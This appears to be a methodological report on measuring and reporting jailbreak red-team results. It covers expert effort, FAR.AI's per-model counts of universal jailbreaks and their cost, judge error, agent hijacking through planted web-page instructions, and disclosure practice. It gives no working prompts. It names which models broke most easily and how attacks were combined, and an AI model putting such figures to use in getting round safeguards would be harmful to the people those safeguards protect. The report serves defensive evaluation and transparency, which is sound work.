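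The report compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, while finding a universal jailbreak for the later one took over seven hours and required a new attack. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well once found, so their success rates would not have shown the roughly 40-fold difference in effort.

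The effort needed for a jailbreak also varies with the type of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of UK AISI's red team, described a model that the team jailbroke in about five hours for biological misuse but in about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have put special effort into blocking a narrow set of biological requests, sometimes with classifiers that cover nothing else. The five-hour figure therefore can't be extended to fraud or hate speech, even on the same model.

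Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". It is rough partly because each figure usually comes from a single search. If every hour of searching had the same chance of success, a search that took seven hours would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. Experts learn as they go, so their chance of success isn't constant, but another team could still plausibly have needed far more or far less time.

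According to Davies, UK AISI's attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress. If they were more skilled when they attacked the later system, the 40-fold increase understates how much the safeguards improved.

Expert hours are most useful for estimating how much effort a real attacker would need to discover an attack. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop something like the seven-hour jailbreak. The effort needed to use a finished jailbreak depends on whether its discoverer shares it and how quickly the AI developer blocks it.

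The number of attackers matters too. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes an expert 100 hours on average and an amateur 1,000. If 1,000 amateurs each spend one hour, and every hour again has the same chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds. Needing 100 hours of expert time would put off most individuals, but a criminal group or a government could pay for it. It also may not protect a product that thousands of people are attacking, especially if they share what they find.

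Expert time also doesn't measure what the attacker gains. UK AISI warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the measure doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

These problems matter less when the same team attacks two systems at about the same time, with the same access and definition of success. If one takes 30 minutes to break and the other takes five hours, as Davies reported for recent models from different providers, the second is probably harder for other attackers to break too.

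### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard expresses effort in dollars. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the nonprofit built 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks from 67 known techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. One experienced red-teamer chose all the expert-guided combinations. The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

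Each attack first had to work on at least half of a small sample of requests in one area, then on half of a larger sample. An attack that passed both tests was then tried on all 72 requests in that area, and FAR.AI counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
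|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The totals, 448 for Grok and 249 for Gemini, combine a random search with an expert's. On Grok, 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. On Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%. The expert used the same techniques on the same models, so knowing which techniques to combine raised the success rate more than tenfold.

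FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of June 29, 2026, and the other three models in the week of July 13, all through their developers' APIs. Each attack was a fixed message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and the models had no agent scaffold. Some techniques in the catalogue rely on parts of the input, such as the system prompt, that API customers control but chat-app users usually don't. The results therefore apply most directly to chat through the API.

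Grok and Gemini ran at their highest reasoning level. Fable 5 and Sol ran at medium level for the initial screening, and no attack on either got far enough to count at a higher level. Timm and colleagues expect more reasoning to make a model harder to jailbreak. If they are right, the ranking would have been the same if all the models had run at the same level, because the two that resisted the attacks were tested with less reasoning.

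#### How the judge affects the count

Three automated evaluators, all based on GPT-5.4 mini, had to agree before a response counted as a success. FAR.AI compared their verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. After rechecking the disagreements, it found that the evaluators had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes.

Because the evaluators missed so many successful attacks, the 75% threshold is stricter than it looks. If those error rates applied evenly to all responses, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average. In biology, the evaluators missed a third of the real successes, so even an attack that always worked would score only about 67%.

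This may help explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak for biological requests on any of the four models. The misses can't be spread that evenly, though, because the expert's attacks reached the threshold in biology ten times on an older model, Grok 4.3. Even so, the random search's null result in biology is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge the high miss rate and argue that it doesn't affect comparisons between models. That seems right for Grok and Gemini, because the evaluators missed about the same share of successes on Grok 4.3 as on Gemini. The miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown, because none of the 200 responses sampled from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a confirmed success. Even so, a difference in judging is unlikely to explain a gap between zero and hundreds of successes.

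#### What the dollar figures include

The cost estimate is roughly the price of one query, multiplied by the number of attacks the attacker tries before finding a universal jailbreak and by the number of queries per attack, with a correction for attacks that are near-copies of one another. Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker first tries each attack on eight requests and runs the full test only on attacks that look promising. Without that screen, the median cost for Grok across the five areas would rise from $164 to $925.

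These figures are the query costs for someone who already has FAR.AI's tools. The formula leaves out the cost of building the tools, hiring an expert or replacing a banned account. Timm and colleagues therefore offer the figures as a relative comparison for attackers without the tools. The ranking stayed the same when they varied their assumptions.

The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit, based on the rule of three, for someone who searches at random through FAR.AI's combinations. Another method might find a universal jailbreak for less, or the random search might never find one.

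#### GPT-5.6 Sol: none found, and several found

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol, although UK AISI had found one in every round of testing before the model's launch. The results are compatible because the two teams ran different tests. UK AISI's experts adapted their attacks, had inside information about the safeguards, and tested long agent tasks. FAR.AI sent fixed attacks through ordinary chat, after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported.

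FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of this version because running them across so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. They present the leaderboard as a minimum standard, meaning that a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art security but one that passes isn't guaranteed to be secure.

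FAR.AI's chief executive has drawn the same distinction. Days after the leaderboard's release, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that a universal jailbreak had gotten Sol to help with cyberattacks. That jailbreak may have been one of UK AISI's.

The contrast gives some idea of how sensitive FAR.AI's method is. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.5, whose safeguards UK AISI had beaten in six hours that spring. OpenAI changed the safeguards on both models after UK AISI's tests, so neither is a clean positive control. But if a method finds no universal jailbreaks on two models that experts had recently broken, its null results shouldn't lower our estimate of what experts could achieve by much. The results are more reassuring about attackers who only copy and combine public techniques, and there may be many more of them than experts.

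### From attempts to harm

A success rate per attempt can differ from the rate of harm in use by orders of magnitude. OpenAI built one of its GPT-5.6 tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the test's error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Sol broke the policy on sexual content in 5.2% of cases on that test, but in only about 0.07% of turns in a simulation based on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Both figures leave out the filters, so most of the roughly 70-fold gap presumably comes from the choice of conversations.

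Neither figure describes people trying to cause harm. How many harmful answers they get depends largely on how many of them try, how long they persist and whether anyone stops them. Suppose that 1,000 people a month seek a harmful answer from a product, and each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success. Suppose also that, where bans are in force, each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the account banned.

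| What the 1,000 people do | How many get a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Make up to 5 attempts, with no bans | 96 |
| Make up to 100 attempts, with no bans | 867 |
| Keep trying until they succeed or a ban stops them | 169 |
| Do the same with up to five accounts each | 605 |

The success rate per attempt is 2% in every row. A company could therefore greatly reduce misuse without improving its model or filters, by detecting attackers sooner and making new accounts harder to open. It could also lower the success rate and still see more misuse if the number of attackers grew or someone published a universal jailbreak. With a shared jailbreak that works 80% of the time, nearly all 1,000 people would succeed within five attempts.

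A harmful answer does not necessarily lead to harm. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and designs its safeguards to put barriers along that chain. Suppose that half of the 605 answers in the last row are usable, one in 100 people who receive a usable answer acts on it, and one in ten of those succeeds. The result is about 0.3 successful acts a month, or roughly one every three months. To estimate the harm the product adds, we would also have to subtract the acts that would have succeeded without it.

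This calculation assumes that the people who get through are typical, and they probably aren't. Someone who opens five accounts to get an answer is likely to be more serious about using it than someone who gives up after five attempts. If five in 100 people who got the answer acted on it, instead of one in 100, the estimate would be five times as high. Safeguards that mostly stop casual attackers can therefore reduce the number of harmful answers much more than they reduce harm.

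Timm and colleagues point out that the attackers who give up may also turn to a more permissive model. If half the people refused by a well-protected product then succeeded with a poorly protected one, the first company's figures would look excellent, but total harm would fall by much less than a reader of those figures would expect.

The calculation is different for agent hijacking because the attacker may not need an account with the AI company. If 10,000 agents read a web page with planted instructions and the attack works 1% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 100 agents without sending the company any prompts, so banning accounts would not stop the attack. The harm depends largely on how many agents read the page, what each agent can do, and how soon someone notices.

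### How results age

After a red-team test, the developer may block the attacks that worked, which makes the measured success rate too high for the current system. The rate becomes too low if attackers invent or publish better attacks, or if the developer loosens a filter that annoyed customers. More than one of these changes can happen in the same month.

OpenAI says that when someone reports a jailbreak of GPT-5.6, it reproduces the attack, mitigates it and tests again. It also planned to run automated red teaming continuously after launch. A jailbreak may therefore stop working within days of being found.

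Other reports get no substantive reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete way to report jailbreaks. So we can't assume that an old jailbreak no longer works, and a developer who says a finding is out of date should be able to name the change that fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third party to publish how long each model's jailbreaks take to fix, which would help readers judge how quickly results go out of date.

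Updates that keep a product's name make it harder to tell which version a result describes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes a new August version of GPT-5.6 Sol in use alongside the July version, which remained in Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI distinguished them by month in its safety documentation, but a tester who recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not know which one had been tested. FAR.AI tested Sol in July, so its null result is only indirect evidence about the August version.

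A newer version isn't always safer. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biological requests, compared with ten for Grok 4.3. In the other four areas, including cyber misuse, it had about as many or more. Someone who retested only biology would have missed that the safeguards hadn't improved in those areas.

If a developer makes changes that could affect a red-team result, even small ones, at random times and once every two weeks on average, the chance that the system is still unchanged after 30 days is about 12%. Repeating every test after each change would be impractical, so it makes sense to combine a test that takes little effort with one that takes much more.

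Rerunning the same attacks every week or so is an easy way to check whether the system has changed, but it can miss changes. With 200 attacks per run, a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% would be statistically significant only about half the time, if the two runs were independent. As with any replay, a lower rate may only mean that the developer has blocked those particular attacks.

A new adaptive search is the most resource-intensive test, but some events justify one regardless of the schedule. These include a new model version, a change to a filter or its threshold, new tools, and a wider group of users. A large increase in capability also justifies one, because the same jailbreak then gives an attacker more capable help.

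A new attack on a competitor's product can also be a reason to retest. Attacks on robust models tend to work on weaker ones, so a jailbreak that beats the best-defended product should worry the developers of the others, even if their systems haven't changed since their last good result.

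## How to report a result and word the claim

Many disputes over red-team results would have been shorter if someone had published a few more facts. OpenAI didn't say how many jailbreaks GPT-5.5's final safeguards had blocked, and news reports gave Gray Swan's 94.3% without making clear how it was counted, though the people who ran the tests presumably knew in both cases.

### The minimum record

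With nine entries, a reader can work out what a success rate measures and how far it applies.

| Entry | What it contains | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested configuration and date | Model version, system prompt, sampling settings, filters and thresholds, tools, account type, first and last day of testing | Any of these can change the rate, and a product can keep its name while they change |
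| Differences from the recommended and deployed configurations | Every known difference, and "unknown" where the testers couldn't find out | The rate may not carry over to a different setup |
| Threat model | Whom the testers imitated, and with what goals, access, skill and budget | A safeguard that stops a novice in a chat app may not stop an expert with API access |
| Counting rule | What counted as a success, and how many attempts each goal got | A one-shot rate and an any-of-ten rate measure different things |
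| Trial unit | Whether one trial is a prompt, a response, a goal or a campaign, and which trials are related | A hundred variations on one attack carry less information than a hundred separate attacks |
| Numerator and denominator | Both as whole numbers, with a note of any trials left out | A percentage alone doesn't show how uncertain it is |
| Judge accuracy | Who or what judged, and the error rates on responses from this system | Judging errors can make one system look worse than another |
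| Effort | People, hours, queries and money, including searches that failed | Ten minutes of work and 200 hours of work deter different attackers |
| Later changes | What the developer has changed since the test, and whether anyone has retested | The result may describe a system that no longer exists |

For an agent, the first entry has to include the harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools and memory. *HarnessSafe* (2026) concludes that a meaningful safety claim has to cover at least the model and its harness together. The paper also points out that an attack success rate counts an attack that the system rejects at first contact the same as one that it blocks only at the last unsafe step. Testers who can see the logs could record how far each failed attack got.

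The second entry matters because even a modest difference can change a conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes an example from a virology test. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, and its model o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommended a harder version in which the model must pick out all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have noted the difference because SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report. Testers may therefore have to update this entry too.

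A report needs to give the number of successes and trials because a 9% success rate could mean 1 success in 11 trials or 900 in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval is 0.2% to 41% in the first case and 8.4% to 9.6% in the second.

If the developer has a written definition of misuse, the counting rule should refer to it. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that red teams should prioritize testing against clear product safety specifications over testing against abstract ethical principles. With such a specification, both sides can check whether a counted success broke a rule the developer had set.

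When a red team tests several configurations, the report needs an entry for each. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes software that keeps a log for each group of related test conditions. The log covers the original request and every altered version of it, and the software scores all the responses by the same criterion. Testers could use the same kind of log to show how adding a filter or changing a system prompt affected the success rate.

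The developer usually has to supply the last entry, because outside testers can't see how a product changes after they finish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which assessed twelve companies' published safety policies. Some commitments had weakened over time, and without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a company had made a sensible adjustment or backed away from its commitment. Outsiders have the same difficulty with a filter whose threshold has changed since the test.

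### Kaur's template

Kaur's preprint on the value of a null result also contains a 22-field reporting template, which testers fill in once for each model and category of harm. The fields include the threat model, the procedure, the trial unit, and the number of trials, harmful results and responses per prompt. Testers also report statistics such as an upper limit on the failure rate, a second limit adjusted for related prompts, and the smallest effect the test was designed to detect, which they must set in advance. Other fields cover how the system handled rephrased requests and how often types of attack that the testers had held back succeeded.

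One field, "claim licensed", records the strongest claim that the evidence supports without further assumptions. For example, a developer might get no harmful answers from AdvBench's 520 prompts. If an unsafe system would fail on 1% of such prompts, Kaur would let the developer claim that the odds of the system being unsafe have fallen at least tenfold. If an unsafe system would fail on only 0.01%, the developer may claim only an upper limit of one in 174 on the failure rate. Kaur wants developers to report the licensed claim instead of saying that they observed no harmful outputs.

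The last field is for harms so rare that no practical benchmark could provide the evidence. The developer would say so there and name the other evidence it relies on.

Kaur says that the template needs only data that a laboratory already holds. That's surely right for the counts, but it seems optimistic for some other fields, such as the procedure's success rate against acceptably safe systems and the distance between the test prompts and real attacks.

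A more serious gap for deployed systems is that none of the template's 22 fields covers the system's configuration. A developer could complete the template without disclosing whether a filter was running or what the system prompt was. An upper limit of 0.57% would then look the same for a model on its own as for a model behind two filters. The template also has no field for the judge or the date, although Kaur writes elsewhere in the paper that changing the scoring rule changes the measured rate. Testers who use the template should add the missing entries from the minimum record.

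#### Nine developer disclosures

Kaur also compared nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025, with the template. Across all nine, only one reported result gave an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful behaviour, and none described how related trials depended on one another.

Kaur doesn't name the one result, but Anthropic's result for Claude 2, four of 328 prompts, fits the description. If Kaur means that result, even the best-documented one leaves out how many of the 1,640 sampled responses were harmful.

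The review is weak evidence about current industry practice. Kaur calls it preliminary and leaves the full audit for a separate publication, so readers can't check how each document scored. The newest of the nine documents is well over a year old. Practice may have improved since, though the missing counts for GPT-5.5 show that gaps remained in April 2026.

### What existing guidance asks about configuration

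The most specific requirement comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Developers must state which versions of a model they tested, whether any was identical to the deployed one, and whether each ran with the full set of deployed safeguards or a reduced one. If none was identical, they must estimate how the tested versions' capabilities differ from the deployed model's to get full credit. A separate criterion covers the safeguards active during testing.

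An example entry for an imaginary model lists two versions with exact timestamps, one from before the developer added safeguards and one identical to the public release. A reader would know which result applied to the product. All the required facts must also be in the same document, and a developer gets no credit for facts that appear only in another paper.

STREAM has 28 criteria, and its first version covers benchmarks, not red teaming. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to matter for red teaming too, but warn that they aren't sufficient for it. A red-team report would need to describe the configuration in more detail than "full" or "reduced", since the success rate can depend on one filter's threshold or on the type of account.

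Reed and colleagues applied the standard to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three models from spring 2025. They chose these reports, all published before the standard, because they were among the most detailed available. Together, the reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, but no report met more than 11 for any single test. None fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, and none specified what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

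UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* outlines a five-step process. A developer first states what its safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions. It then lists the safeguards it plans to use in the deployed system, including measures that stop users from getting harmful behaviour, keep attackers out altogether, and keep both kinds of measure effective over time. Next it collects evidence, which can come from attacks on all the safeguards together or on individual components. Finally, it plans regular reassessments and writes a justification, which it might publish in redacted form.

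A developer who follows this outline will have the deployed configuration on file, but readers also need a list of how each tested system differed from it, which the outline doesn't separately require. That list is particularly important when components were tested individually, because the success rates against each component don't determine the rate against the combined system.

NIST's guidance is voluntary and concerns a different kind of test, the automated benchmark. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency took comments on its draft, AI 800-2, until March 31, 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union cooperate on such methods, built on the draft that July. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to match the conditions of real use as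 far as is practical. Evaluators who adjust their procedure as they go should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

That last piece of advice would suit red teams, since they constantly adjust their procedure. But the network's guidance excludes safeguard testing, red teaming and the interpretation of results.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force. As Stelling and colleagues explain, the AI Act puts legal obligations on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and signing the code is one way to demonstrate compliance. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results hold in real-world conditions, so a developer who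 relies on a test of a different configuration seems obliged to explain why the result carries over. Reproducing a test also requires knowing what was tested. But these general principles don't specify which settings a developer must write down.

In comments on an earlier NIST draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) noted that a developer's risk assessments and safeguards may not apply to products that other companies build on its model. It wanted the US government to advise developers on how to communicate that uncertainty. Testers can already do much of this by comparing STREAM's description of the tested version with UK AISI's list of deployed safeguards and recording every mismatch.

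### Rewording an invented result

Suppose a company sells API access to a model and recommends a system prompt with instructions on handling requests about hacking. Testers draw 200 harmful goals at random from a much longer list and attack the model without the recommended prompt. They try each goal up to ten times, revising the attack after each failure and stopping at the first success. People check all the automated judge's verdicts and correct its mistakes. In March, the testers achieve 94 of the 200 goals. In April, they repeat the procedure on the same model snapshot, with the recommended prompt in place and everything else unchanged, and achieve 18.

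If the goals are independent, the exact method Kaur recommends gives a 95% interval of 40% to 54% for the first result and 5% to 14% for the second. Groups of similar goals would widen both intervals.

The recommended prompt lowered the rate by 38 percentage points. The interval for that reduction depends on which goals the testers achieved the second time. If all 18 goals achieved then were among the 94 achieved the first time, the interval runs from about 31 to 45 points. If none were, it runs from about 29 to 47. The testers should therefore publish how many goals changed from success to failure and how many changed from failure to success.

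Gringras proposes that developers publish every safety score alongside the number needed to harm for the expected deployment setup. This measure, which doctors use for side effects, is the number of cases for each extra harm, or 1 divided by the difference in rates. Here it is 1/0.38, or about 2.6, so a customer who leaves out the prompt gives these attackers about one extra success for every two or three goals they pursue.

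The same two results could lead to very different statements:

| Type of statement | Wording |
|---|---|
| Headline | "AI model's safeguards fail 47% of the time" |
| Critic's overclaim | "Nearly half of all attacks on this product succeed, so it isn't safe to use" |
| Developer's overclaim in reply | "The testers used the wrong settings. With the right ones, our safeguards block over 99% of attacks" |
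| Licensed claim without the prompt | "In March, without the recommended system prompt, our testers achieved 94 of 200 hacking goals within ten attempts each (47%, 95% interval 40% to 54%)" |
| Licensed claim with the prompt | "In April, with the recommended prompt and the same model, they achieved 18 of the same 200 goals within ten attempts each (9%, 95% interval 5% to 14%)" |
| Licensed claim for deployment when its configuration is unknown | "We don't know which setups customers use, so we can't give a success rate for the product in use" |

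The headline omits that the model was tested without its recommended prompt and that testers had ten attempts at each request. A newspaper could include the prompt in a few more words: "Testers beat AI model on 94 of 200 hacking requests, but only 18 with its recommended prompt".

The critic goes further and calls 47% the share of attacks that succeed, but it is the share of goals the testers achieved. They made between 1,154 and 2,000 attempts in March, depending on how many tries each success took, so between 5% and 8% of attempts worked. The critic also judges safety without saying what would count as safe enough. Developers rarely say this either. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

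The developer's 99% is arithmetically correct, since 18 of the testers' at least 1,838 attempts in April worked, which is just under 1%. But the developer has switched from counting goals to counting attempts without telling anyone. By the same measure, its safeguards blocked at least 91% of attempts in March, when attackers achieved nearly half their goals. The complaint about wrong settings is also too strong, because some customers may run the model exactly as the testers did.

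The claims that the evidence supports for the two setups are longer, but neither side could reasonably dispute them. Each includes the date, the setup, the number of attempts and the counts. Because the testers drew the 200 goals at random from a longer list, the intervals apply to that whole list, for attackers who work as the testers did. If the testers had picked the goals by hand, they could still report the counts, but they would have to argue that the goals were typical before applying the intervals to any others.

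The testers might be able to say more about the product in use if the company shared its records. If every customer ran one of the two tested setups, the average success rate for the same attacks would lie between the two measured rates. But if customers add their own tools, filters or instructions, their rates could be higher or lower than both measured rates.

Evaluators who can't give a rate should say so, even if it may feel unhelpful, because otherwise readers will usually choose whichever of the two numbers they prefer. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, has a good rule for such cases. Evaluators state the remaining risk for a specified configuration, counting only controls they have tested. They record it as an upper limit or an explicit abstention, and never treat a missing result as zero.

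### Reasons to keep details back

The minimum record gives attackers very little help. It includes details such as the denominator and the judge's error rate, but leaves out working prompts and harmful answers, which are the dangerous parts of a red-team report. GAO withheld its prompts because full reporting can help attackers.

Whether to publish the configuration is harder to decide, because the exact wording of a system prompt or the threshold of a filter could help someone design an attack around it. Even the comparison in the invented case is of some use to an attacker, because it shows that products without the recommended prompt are about five times as easy to beat. The testers could reasonably hold that result back until the company has warned its customers.

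McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public document, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that third party. When Reed and colleagues graded the three model reports, they were willing to count a withheld detail as reported if such a statement covered it.

How much this helps depends on what the third party confirms. If it says only that it reviewed the evaluation, readers learn almost nothing about the setup. It could instead confirm that the filters in the test had the same settings as those in the public product on a given date, which would answer the main question without revealing the settings. The third party also needs enough access to check, which UK AISI lacked for GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

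Developers may also object that their safeguards are trade secrets. UK AISI accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and says not everyone involved needs to see all of them. A developer can still disclose that it has an output filter, whether the filter was on, and how many harmless requests it blocks, without explaining how the filter works. For a secret system prompt, the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text. In a later dispute, a third party could use the fingerprint to confirm which prompt the testers had faced.

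Keeping the test itself secret is easier to justify, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that the UK institute would publish selected results but keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. This justifies hiding the test requests, but not the counting rule or the number of trials. And when only selected results are published, readers can't tell what the others looked like.

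Confidentiality agreements are probably the largest obstacle for outside testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic both run programs that pay researchers for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction and require them to sign such an agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless the company consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A tester bound by such terms can't publish the number of successful attacks, let alone the configuration tested. If the developer decides which findings are published, they will tend to make its safeguards look better.

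Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the agreements but narrow them. Researchers would still have to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. They could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed, and they could tell governments and other affected companies at any time. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and publishes its own results, so he has an interest in looser terms. But the proposal closely follows long-standing practice in software security, and Anthropic already runs one similar program. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an agreement, and can publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

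In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected company and publish totals for each model. Their example is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the center. The tool is at an early stage and works only if AI companies choose to respond.

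Fear of lawsuits is another reason for companies to stay silent, and a clearinghouse wouldn't remove it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a company that documents its model's risks may be creating evidence for people who later sue it. Voluntary standards such as STREAM can't do much about this, because a company that fears lawsuits can decline to follow them. Legislation might help, but existing laws were not written for test results. California's SB-53, for instance, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework.

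Testers can avoid some of these problems by settling, before they sign anything, which of the nine entries they will be free to publish, who will hold the rest, and when any embargo ends. The developer has much less reason to agree to these terms after a bad result.
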